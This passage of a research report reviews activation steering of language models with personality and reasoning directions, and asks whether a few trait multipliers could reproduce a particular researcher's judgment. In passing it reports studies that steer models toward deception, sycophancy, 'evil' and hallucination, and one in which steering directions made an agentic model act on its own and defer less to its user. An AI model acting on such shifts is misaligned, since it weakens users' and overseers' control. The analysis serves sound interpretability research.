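The Big Five cover sociability and tidiness as much as thought. Carl Jung's psychological types come closer to thinking styles, because they concern how people take in information and make judgments. The modern version has eight "functions", which are the introverted and extraverted forms of thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition. Introverted thinking, for example, means examining the logic beneath an idea, and extraverted intuition means generating new possibilities. The scheme has much weaker scientific support than the Big Five. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it only as a set of labels.

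The study began with more than 2,100 fictional characters. A large model wrote a self-description for each, guided by traits that survey respondents had given the character. Three smaller models then answered a questionnaire in character, which produced a score from 0 to 100 for each function.

To find the direction for one function, Zai and colleagues took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. The model answered five open-ended questions as each character, including one about what decides whether you accept a new theory, reject it or keep exploring it. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups. For a pair of functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and again compared the top ten with the bottom ten, so the pair's direction could differ from the sum of the two single directions.

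Steering changed the questionnaire score for all eight functions in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the lowest and highest steered scores ranged from 12 points for extraverted thinking to 53 for extraverted feeling. The gaps ranged from 10 to 25 points in Qwen3 8B and from 11 to 50 in Gemma 3 4B.

Most of this movement was downwards. No function rose more than 10.8 points above its normal score, partly because the normal scores were already high. Llama's score for introverted thinking, the function closest to logical rigour, was normally 87.9, and steering could lower it to 73.2 but raise it only to 91.8.

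The comparison between pairs and single functions is relevant to the formula for the steered researcher, which assumes that a combination of tendencies is a sum of separate directions. Zai and colleagues found the weighted sum of two single directions closest to the pair's own direction, and measured the difference. Suppose the single directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the pair's direction, which has length 1, were (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The closest weighted sum is (2/3, 2/3, 0), which leaves a residual of length 1/3 because both single directions have 0 as their third entry.

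| What the two single directions had to reproduce | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own pair, average of 12 pairs | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Introverted intuition + extraverted thinking | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Introverted thinking + extraverted intuition | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Introverted sensing + extraverted intuition | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| An unrelated pair, average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
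| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table gives residuals as lengths, which are squared to get shares of variance. A residual of 0.38 is therefore only about 14 per cent of the variance, so the single directions account for most of a typical pair. For introverted sensing with extraverted intuition in Llama, though, they miss about 42 per cent. Gemma's low averages are weaker evidence than they seem, since even unrelated functions reproduced its pairs fairly well, probably because its directions resemble one another more.

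Some of the residual may also come from the choice of characters, because with only ten at each end, their individual quirks won't fully average out. Computing the same single direction from two different sets of characters would show how large this effect is. Zai and colleagues also didn't steer a model with the fitted sum and compare the result with steering along the pair's own direction, so how much the residual matters for behaviour is unclear.

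### A questionnaire score is not a way of solving problems

When steering raises a model's score for introverted thinking, the model agrees more strongly with statements about examining the logic of ideas, but it may or may not examine any logic. Zai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure what the model reports about itself, and that they didn't check whether people would see the function in its answers.

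There is some evidence that different directions control a model's self-reports and its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the directions that change what a model says about its appetite for risk are geometrically separate from those that change the risks it takes. The self-report directions also overlap considerably with one another. Without the part they shared, directions built from Big Five profiles kept only about a third of their effect on the model's self-reports. A "personality direction" may therefore partly change how the model answers questionnaires in general.

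Tests of ability give a rough idea of how much trait steering affects problem-solving. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B towards and away from each Big Five trait. The model's MMLU score, normally 69.3 per cent, never changed by more than 2.2 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the changes ranged from a 6-point drop to a 2-point rise. All eleven reported ARC scores are multiples of 2 per cent, which would be very unlikely with the stated 500 questions. The sample may have been nearer 50, in which case a 6-point drop means three fewer correct answers.

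With higher conscientiousness, the model scored slightly lower on both tests. Such a small drop is good news for someone who only wants a tidier or friendlier assistant. We learn less from it about researchers, whose most distinctive judgments are usually about questions that, unlike the test questions, have no right answer yet.

### Adding several traits together

Describing a person requires several traits at once. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, report that trait directions can be added, subtracted and scaled almost like ordinary numbers. They used Anthropic's procedure to find ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and described them as roughly at right angles to each other. Moving along one direction therefore leaves the position along the others nearly unchanged.

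Their clearest evidence comes from Qwen 2.5-7B, with another model scoring each trait out of 100. The "inventive" direction alone raised inventiveness from 63.3 to 88.4, and the "nervous" direction alone raised nervousness from 13.0 to 45.6. Adding both directions gave 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as adding each one separately. Carelessness, a side effect, rose from 2.8 to 11.2 with both, an increase exactly equal to the sum of the increases that the two directions caused separately.

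Other pairs of directions are far from perpendicular. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.75 for calm and dependable, and 0.64 for outgoing and careless. Feng and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes in the model's training text, in which outgoing people are often impulsive. They argue that such side effects are harmless as long as they are predictable. But the outgoing direction would also push a model of an outgoing, meticulous researcher towards carelessness, and the model would need another direction to correct this.

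Their tables also include a case where the effects of two directions are not additive. Subtracting the "compassionate" direction alone lowered compassion by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the "outgoing" direction also applied, the same subtraction lowered it only from 91.0 to 85.3, whereas additive effects would have lowered it to about 72. Feng and colleagues present this second experiment as evidence of independence, because extraversion barely changed when they varied compassion. But the outgoing direction seems to have prevented most of the drop in compassion.

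Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They steered two 8-billion-weight models towards and away from each Big Five trait, and had another model rate all five traits in the answers from 1 to 5. In Llama 3 8B, the openness direction moved openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 points the other way, so the side effect was larger than the intended one. After they adjusted the five directions to be exactly at right angles to one another, the openness direction still moved openness by 2.9 points and neuroticism by 3.0.

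This result is possible because the directions are at right angles only at the layer where the steering happens. Later layers turn the changed activation into text through many nonlinear steps, so two separate pushes can have overlapping effects. The rating model may also contribute by rating a curious, open-minded answer as calm and friendly too, as a human reader might. Bhandari and colleagues didn't use human raters to check for this. Their adjusted directions also made the writing less fluent than in the group's earlier work.

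One could choose the multipliers jointly to cancel these side effects, so the interference doesn't mean that a person needs more numbers. But it limits which people the multipliers can represent. For example, a researcher who is very open but also anxious would be hard to represent. In Llama, with the directions at right angles, raising openness by 2.9 points lowers neuroticism by 3.0. Adding enough of the neuroticism direction to cancel that drop would lower openness by about 1.3 points, nearly half of the intended increase, if the effects are additive at all. This doesn't include the effect of correcting the other three traits.

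Other work suggests partial remedies. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) finds that interference is the main obstacle to setting several traits at once. Its solution is to learn the directions one after another, each from activations that already include the earlier changes. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making the directions orthogonal does solve the problem, but it measures whether one trait stays controllable while a second one changes, whereas Bhandari and colleagues measured whether the other traits stay unchanged. Both results can be true, and imitating a particular person requires both properties.

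The overlap can also extend well beyond a few pairs of directions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tests five directions in a model that can search the web and run code. All five, including the one for deference, mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. The directions also had smaller, distinct effects on which tools the model used. The autonomy direction raised code execution from 0 to 48 per cent of tool calls, while the tool-use direction made 88 per cent of tool calls web searches.

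Traits do not appear to be independent, though the effects of some pairs add up at moderate strengths. Almost all the evidence comes from small models, and traits may be more separate in larger ones.

### Which behaviours steer well

Steering works better for some traits than for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two models and finds that steering mostly amplifies exaggerated and undesirable styles. In the smaller model, the most steerable traits were being hyperbolic, impolite, rigid about protocol and prone to hallucination. Steering didn't make that model more respectful or dependable, because it was already both.

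Feng and colleagues saw the same imbalance. Their "careless" direction raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100, while their "dependable" direction moved dependability only from 93.5 to 93.7. They call the low end of agreeableness "self-interested" and define it as competitive, sceptical and direct, with a taste for critical evaluation. This is the trait most like the sceptical colleague with her curt two-sentence verdict, and it was one of the hardest to move. In Qwen, doubling the usual multiplier raised it only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages selfishness, although a Llama model scored highly on the same trait in another of their tests. The label is also a problem because it ties scepticism to selfishness, and many sceptical researchers are generous.

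Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made the broadest comparison between kinds of behaviour. They built a direction for each of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, then compared steering with telling the model whom to play or how to behave. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how well each answer showed the target behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
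|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering was slightly better than prompting for personality and far worse for public figures. The public figures named are Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking, so this is close to a test of the compression claim on actual researchers. It was an easier test than the claim requires, because each figure had a separate direction and didn't have to be built from general traits.

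Bas and Novak explain the gap by saying that a direction can shift how the model tends to respond but can't supply what Curie knew and did. The prompting score shows that the model had learned enough about Curie to play her when asked. The direction didn't bring that knowledge out, which counts against the idea that a few coordinates can bring out everything the model associates with a person.

However, Bas and Novak steered at only one layer of one small model, and steering may work better for knowledge at another layer. The pirate persona also did badly, and a pirate voice doesn't need much knowledge, so a lack of facts can't be the whole explanation. Steering may also have failed because it made answers worse in general. Across all behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance, against about 80 for prompted ones, and their coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Stronger steering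 lowered both scores. The rating of 89.1 for prompting should also be read cautiously, since GPT-4.1 was judging whether an answer resembled Curie, and an answer can do that without being one she would have given.

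## What adding a direction can and cannot change

The third premise is that steering a model to a researcher's position reproduces her judgments. This could be false even if every trait direction changed exactly one trait and had no side effects. Adding the same vector can have different effects on different problems, so the premise doesn't fail merely because a researcher responds differently to each one.

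### Why the same shift affects problems differently

Let F stand for everything a model computes after the steered layer, so that F(h) is the output it produces from the activation h. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, a paper on fitting models to individual users, give the usual approximation for a small shift:

F(h + a·v) − F(h) ≈ a·J(h)v

J(h) is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each entry of h. Because the later layers are nonlinear, J depends on h, which in turn depends on the text the model is reading. The effect of steering therefore varies between problems, even though the vector v and the multiplier a stay the same. The approximation's error grows roughly with the square of the shift's size. Du and colleagues also point out that the approximation doesn't guarantee that a larger multiplier will produce more of the trait.

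Suppose an activation had only two entries, s for how sceptical the model is and f for how serious a flaw it has detected in a research plan. The later layers multiply the two, so the strength of the model's objection is s × f. Without steering, s = 1, and steering adds a fixed amount to s.

| Plan | Flaw (f) | Objection, unsteered | Objection with 2 added to s | Objection with 4 added to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
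| Sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small sample | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Missing control | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

Adding 2 to s raises the objection by 0, 2 or 6, depending on the plan. The sound plan gets no increase, and the plan with the missing control gets the largest. These differences come entirely from f, which the model had already computed before the steering, so the steering did not supply the apparent good judgment.

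If the last two columns represent two researchers, they disagree about how strongly to object but always rank the plans in the same order, because both use the same f. No value of s produces a third researcher who is lenient about missing controls but harsh about small samples. Capturing her judgment requires a second direction that changes how much each flaw matters, and capturing another of her peculiarities may require a third.

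The same holds for any number of directions. If two steered personas have multipliers a₁ to aₖ and b₁ to bₖ, their answers to a problem x differ, for small shifts, by about

(a₁ − b₁)·J(x)v₁ + … + (aₖ − bₖ)·J(x)vₖ

The terms J(x)v₁ to J(x)vₖ come from the model and are the same for both personas. Only the k differences between their multipliers depend on the people being modeled. With ten directions, we could measure how much the two personas disagree on ten suitable problems, solve for the ten differences, and predict their disagreement on every other problem. Larger shifts make the equations nonlinear, but they still have only ten unknowns.

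Ten multipliers are enough to capture two researchers' disagreements over five hundred plans if those disagreements follow from ten general tendencies, but probably not if one of them distrusts a particular method because she once lost a year to it.

### Counting the settings

In theory, ten multipliers could hold any amount of information, because a number can have endlessly many digits. In practice, tiny changes to a multiplier make no visible difference and large ones ruin the text, as Frising and Balcells found. So suppose that each of ten directions has five levels that a reader could tell apart: much less than normal, less, normal, more, and much more. The number of possible settings is

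5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

There are 9,765,625 possible settings, enough to give everyone in Austria a different one. Choosing one setting takes about 23 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Ten directions with five levels each allow about ten million settings. That is about 23 bits of information, slightly less than a computer normally uses to store three letters of text. A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, and these settings can produce at most ten million of them. Using ten levels per direction instead of five only raises the total to 33 bits. A researcher's knowledge of her field therefore has to come from something other than the settings.

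This count covers only the multipliers and assumes that everybody shares the same ten directions. The directions themselves are much larger. In Du and colleagues' system, one vector has 4,096 entries and takes up about 65,000 bits. A vector built from one researcher's own writing could therefore contain far more about her than any setting of shared traits. However, that would be a different proposal from the compression claim. Several of the most impressive steering results rely on vectors of this larger kind.

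### How a small signal can call up a lot

Twenty-three bits is very little information, but a name in a prompt doesn't carry much more. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes about 17 bits, so a two-token name takes at most 34. Yet naming Marie Curie in a prompt is enough for a model to write about radium and pitchblende in a plausible voice, because its training text contained a great deal about her. The name itself contains none of this information and can only draw on what the model has already learned.

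The bit count alone doesn't refute the compression claim, because a few coordinates might select a researcher the way a name does. Beckmann and Butlin's gateway idea would have to work this way.

The post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a model producing a whole character without changing its weights. A base model has only learned to continue text, and companies normally turn it into an assistant with further training. The post instead describes training one vector for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, or three per layer in some runs, on up to 20,000 example conversations. With these vectors added, the base model answered questions, followed instructions and called itself an AI assistant. It came close to the official assistant version of Qwen3-4B on a simple test of 25 tasks, graded by another model. It was worst at ending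 its turn. In one of the better runs, it typically managed six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's lines too.

The author also varied the strength of the vectors. At about three times the normal strength, the model tended to write in Spanish, and at high strengths it wrote almost the same text whatever the input was. The Jacobian argument, that the problem determines the effect of a shift, therefore applies to small shifts but not to ones this large.

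A single multiplier turns this assistant on, but the vectors it scales contain between 92,000 and 276,000 trained numbers. The assistant is also about the easiest character to elicit from a recent base model, whose training text presumably contains many conversations with AI assistants.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used far fewer numbers to train Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and adjusted only 13 numbers (26 bytes) rather than all 7.6 billion weights. These numbers control how fixed random matrices are combined into a small change to the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 numbers, and to 95 per cent with 120.

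Some of that gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, because the same model scored 88 per cent on GSM8K without this training in another of their set-ups. But training 13 numbers also helped on harder problems, raising the average score across six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1. Retraining every weight raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues add that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

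This is probably the best evidence that a handful of numbers can greatly change how a model thinks. However, these numbers change the model's weights rather than scale a fixed direction. If the weights change by ΔW, the activation changes by ΔW·x, which depends on the input x from the start, whereas the formula for a steered researcher has no term that depends on x.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one constant vector at each layer and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. This raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0 to 87.2 per cent, the same score as full retraining. In some other models, it fell five to seven points short of full retraining. An earlier post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, reports that a vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt raised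 a small base model's accuracy on similar problems from 11 to 63 per cent.

Adding a constant vector can improve a model's arithmetic, even though every problem needs different steps, partly because each word the model writes affects the words that follow. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that the vector at the last layer works mostly on the first word of the answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector contains no arithmetic, but an answer that opens with "Step" tends to continue as a worked solution, which the model can already write.

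### What a direction cannot call up

None of these experiments required the vector to supply a fact the model hadn't already learned. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues call it a working assumption that steering vectors can only strengthen features a model already has. Their results are consistent with this assumption but don't prove it. A vector with thousands of free entries could probably store a little new information if someone trained it to. Multipliers on shared trait directions cannot do this, because they add only the 23 bits.

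Suppose the researcher who doubted the plan for a lie detector discovered last month that such detectors fail on long conversations, and hasn't told anyone yet. Increasing the model's scepticism might lead it to raise this failure as a possibility, along with dozens of others, but the setting contains no information about which one she observed. Her doubts about the next detector will depend on that observation, so the steered model's judgments will soon differ from hers for a reason unrelated to her personality.

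The same problem affects a researcher whose work is public but obscure. Where the model has learned nothing specific about her, it will presumably default to what researchers in her field usually think. It would then reproduce only the judgment she shares with them, which didn't need to be copied from her.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test the difference between calling up an ability and adding one. The study used nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking" version that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Four of the thinking versions learned by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, four learned by distillation (copying reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1), and one learned in both ways.

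For each pair of models, Venhoff and colleagues sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds. They then trained one vector per kind to make the base model produce that kind of step. In the hybrid, the base model generated the text. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add.

| Base model and its thinking version | How the thinking version learned | Base | Hybrid | Thinking |
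|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 |

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the models trained only by reinforcement learning, and an average of about 11 per cent for the other five.

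The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches it new steps. Vectors added to the base model can trigger only the steps it could already perform. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the method for training the vectors may also have found worse ones for the distilled models. The larger distilled models recovered more than the smaller ones, perhaps because larger base models have already learned more kinds of reasoning.

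A copy of a researcher resembles the distilled models because it is meant to reproduce somebody else's thinking. A few vectors might elicit most of her way of working if it consists of steps the model can already carry out. But if she has developed methods that are rare in the training text, the vectors would elicit little of them, and those methods are probably what make her worth copying.

Morris and colleagues found a similar divide. Training their 13 numbers with rewards gave 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, while training them on written solutions gave 83 per cent. They suggest that a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant, whereas a written solution contains many details with nothing to mark which ones matter. Somebody who wants to copy a researcher has mainly her writing, and no answer key for checking whether a model thinks as she does. The researcher herself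 would have to provide the rewards that worked better for such small updates, by judging the model's attempts.

### Steering habits of reasoning

Adding a direction seems most promising for capturing a researcher's reasoning habits, because these habits recur across subjects, models already have them, and they don't depend on any one fact.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had earlier found directions for several reasoning behaviours. They used GPT-4o to label the sentences in 500 chains of reasoning by what they did, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example. The direction for backtracking is the average activation around backtracking sentences minus the overall average. In three distilled models tested on 50 new tasks, adding a direction made its behaviour more frequent and subtracting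 it made the behaviour less frequent.

These directions seem to capture more than a habit of using certain words. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a backtracking direction taken from a base model triggered backtracking in the version trained to reason. The direction did more than make words such as "wait" more likely. So the base model already had something related to backtracking, and the later training used it.

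The experiment on the 50 tasks measured how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the answers improved. A researcher's habit of checking is valuable because she checks the right things. A model that says "wait" in every paragraph shows a similar habit when the behaviour is counted, but without much of the benefit.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) measured both backtracking and accuracy in three models with 32 billion weights each. The models did a lot of apparently pointless checking. In 84 to 89 per cent of the chains of reasoning, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping.

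Researchers found a direction for confidence by interrupting the model after it proposed an answer and having it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The direction is the model's average activations for high ratings minus those for low ratings. Adding it from a proposed answer onwards shortened the rest of the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens, with about four fewer proposed answers. Subtracting it lengthened the reasoning by about 2,500 tokens, with nearly five more proposed answers. A single direction can therefore make a model more decisive or more hesitant with little change in its accuracy at mathematics.

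When Cheng and colleagues added the direction from the first token, Olmo 3 32B's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, the score was 79.2. The drop to 75.8 is about six answers out of 120, so it may be partly chance, though the other two models also lost a little on the AIME. They think that early confidence makes the model commit at steps where it should have reconsidered. The same amount of confidence can therefore reduce accuracy early in a problem and do no harm later, but a fixed multiplier doesn't adjust for this.

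Timing mattered even more in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids. They steered only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning. With the full method, two of these hybrids closed about 77 per cent of the gap on two tests. Adding the same vectors at random places closed 28 per cent of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base model. Keeping the places but choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20 to 28 per cent.

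In the hybrid, a few vectors supplied the steps, but the finished thinking model ran alongside the base model throughout to determine when to use them. The hybrid is therefore weaker evidence for the compression claim than the small number of vectors suggests. To steer a model into checking when a particular researcher would check, one would need either the researcher herself or something that already predicts when she would do so.

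*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* tries to set the timing with simple rules. Its eight personas correspond to stages of mathematical problem-solving, from an "interpreter" who restates the problem to an "arbiter" who commits to an answer. The study tracked how active each persona's direction was in each paragraph of a model's reasoning and looked for patterns that predicted a correct answer. In one model, for example, the answer was more likely to be wrong if the "monitor", who keeps track of progress and confusion, was still active at the end.

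The researchers turned each model's five most predictive patterns into a schedule, such as adding the interpreter in the first paragraph, and tested it on 504 academic questions.

| Model | Accuracy without steering (%) | Accuracy with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4 | 48.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0 | 38.5 |

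With 504 questions, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance, but Phi-4's loss of 14.5 points is too large for that. The study used steering layers and strengths chosen on a different set of personas, which may have contributed to the loss.

The persona labels also may not mean much here, because random directions predicted correct answers about as well as the eight persona directions did. This is less surprising given that the eight directions have low effective rank. Personas with names as different as "planner" and "verifier" may amount to the same few broad changes in these models' activations.

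### Directions that depend on the problem

If a fixed vector is too crude, the steering can vary with the text. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) bases this variation on how prompts affect a model. Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write an answer under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the shift that the instruction caused. This shift was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering applies an equally strong shift at every token.

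They therefore kept a single direction z but let its strength depend on the current activation h:

h becomes h + a·max(0, w·h + b)·z

Training chooses w and b so that the shifts resemble those a successful prompt produces. Where w·h + b is negative, the method applies no shift. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale from 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting.

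| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, fixed strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
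| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helps a good deal when a direction is added at a single layer. If it is added at all layers, a fixed strength works almost as well as a varying one, and slightly better in one model. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the constant addition to where it is needed, which fits the Jacobian argument. For broad traits, then, the gap between fixed and varying strength depends mostly on how the direction is added.

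Steering at all layers might also have narrowed the gap Bas and Novak found between directions and prompts for famous scientists. But evil and sycophancy are broad tendencies, and a method that matches prompts on them could still fail to do so for an individual scientist.

Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on formatting instructions suggest that a single direction is poorly suited to specifying details. Even the best method that varied a direction's strength reached only 71.9 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 85.7 for prompting. Some instructions included a detail, such as the number of sections an answer should have. One direction can represent "divide the answer into sections", but it has no natural way to specify two sections rather than three. For several instructions, no single direction came close to reproducing the prompt's effect, however its strength was varied. A researcher's view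 about which control a certain kind of experiment needs is likely to be too specific for one direction as well.

Du and colleagues went further and let the direction itself change with the problem. Their system, FleetPilot, builds a small collection of vectors for each user from the user's past writing. It runs a past request and the user's actual response through the model twice, once with other material from the same user in the prompt and once with material from other people. The difference in activations between the two runs becomes a vector. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past cases, averages their vectors and adds the result.

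One of their tests is close to this report's subject. The model writes a paper's abstract in its author's style, given the title and some keywords, and is scored on word overlap with the real abstract. The other tests used news headlines and personalised web tasks.

| Method | Headlines (word overlap) | Abstracts (word overlap) | Web tasks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's past examples in the prompt, best result | 0.167 | 0.377 | 0.842 |
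| Fixed vector per user, best result | 0.171 | 0.395 | 0.850 |
| FleetPilot, steering the whole layer's output | 0.174 | 0.395 | 0.846 |
| FleetPilot, full version | 0.182 | 0.399 | 0.857 |

All the steering methods in the table also had the user's past examples in the prompt, so the vectors only had to add to what those examples already supplied. The full version of FleetPilot beat the best fixed vector on every test, but by small margins. It also changed three things at once: how it computes the vectors, where in the layer it adds them, and whether they depend on the request. Du and colleagues never tested the effect of request dependence separately. The third row of the table comes closest to such a test. That version uses vectors that depend on the request but adds them in the ordinary place, and it does about as well as a fixed vector, so most of the final improvement may come from where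 FleetPilot adds the vectors.

Word overlap is a poor measure of thinking. An author's past papers are mostly on their usual topics, so a vector computed from them may push the model towards the right vocabulary. Du and colleagues acknowledge that topic and factual content can leak into their vectors. Abstracts also report finished work, whereas the safety proposals need the earlier judgment about whether the work was worth doing.

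FleetPilot stores up to a hundred vectors per user, which take up a little less than a megabyte. That is several million bits, compared with 23 bits for ten trait directions at five levels each. The system adapts to each new request by looking up a record of what the same person did in similar cases, which a list of traits couldn't replace.

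## How much of a person's judgment is general tendency

A list of traits could replace FleetPilot's record of a user's past cases only if the user's choices mostly followed from a few general tendencies. Premise 2 implies that a researcher's choices do follow from such tendencies, because it treats her way of thinking as a position in persona space. We can test this claim without looking inside a language model, since it is about people. It depends on whether a researcher who is more sceptical than her colleagues is more sceptical about nearly everything, or only about certain kinds of experiment.

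### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of people's answers is general and how much is particular to the question. Survey researchers call a question an item, and the study treats each answer as a sum of four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is everyone's average answer to that question. The other three parts add up to one person's deviation from it. The person signal is the stable part of her average deviation across all questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of her deviation on this question beyond that average. Noise is whatever would change if she answered again.

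Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo rate from 0 to 100 how much they would enjoy three things. Each cell lists the four parts in the order of the formula.

| | A party | A museum visit | An evening alone with a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 + 5 + 10 + 3 = 58 | 60 + 5 + 0 − 4 = 61 | 65 + 5 − 10 + 1 = 61 |
| Ben | 40 + 0 − 20 − 1 = 19 | 60 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 62 | 65 + 0 + 20 − 1 = 84 |
| Cleo | 40 − 5 + 10 − 2 = 43 | 60 − 5 + 0 + 2 = 57 | 65 − 5 − 10 + 0 = 50 |

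Ada tends to give ratings 5 points above average and Cleo 5 points below. Ben has no such tendency, but he likes parties much less than most people and solitary reading much more. With only one round of answers, we couldn't tell whether his 19 for the party reflected a lasting dislike or a bad day. Separating the person-by-item signal from noise requires asking the same people the same questions twice.

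Predicting 40, 60 and 65 for all three people would miss their actual ratings by less than 10 points on average, but would not distinguish between them. Ahn and colleagues therefore measure individual fidelity by subtracting the item mean from both the real answer and the prediction, then correlating the resulting deviations across all people and questions. The square of this correlation is 0 if the predicted deviations are unrelated to the real ones and 1 if they match perfectly.

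Few studies have tested whether a language model predicts a person's answers better than the item mean, which is the average answer to each question across participants. Ahn and colleagues classified 52 experimental papers that use language models as stand-ins for people. Only six checked predictions against each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of those six compared the model with the item mean.

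### Asking the same people twice

The study used four public datasets. The main one, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), is a survey with more than 500 questions, some of which participants answered again about four weeks later. The analysis covers 2,057 people and 49 repeated questions. GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers to those 49 questions using a description built from their other answers.

On an ordinary measure of accuracy, covering a wider set of the survey's questions, the model reached 89.0 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, while the item means reached 92.6 per cent. The item means also outperformed the models in the other three datasets, and in every one the model's individual fidelity was low, between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent.

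The models did use some information about each person. In one dataset, individual fidelity was 4.44 per cent. When the researchers reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else, individual fidelity never exceeded 0.036 per cent in 10,000 attempts.

The repeated answers show how much a better model could have predicted. The first column of numbers in this table splits the variance in people's deviations from the item means into parts. The second gives the percentage of each part that the model recovered, and the third gives the percentage that the person's own earlier answers recovered.

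| Part of the deviation | Share of variance (%) | Recovered by the model (%) | Recovered by earlier answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4 | 32 | 88 |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8 | 10 | 58 |
| Noise | 38.8 | – | – |

Stable signal therefore makes up 61.2 per cent of the variance, and nearly nine tenths of that signal is specific to the question. Most of what the model missed was a lasting feature of the person, so it can't be explained by people answering surveys more or less at random.

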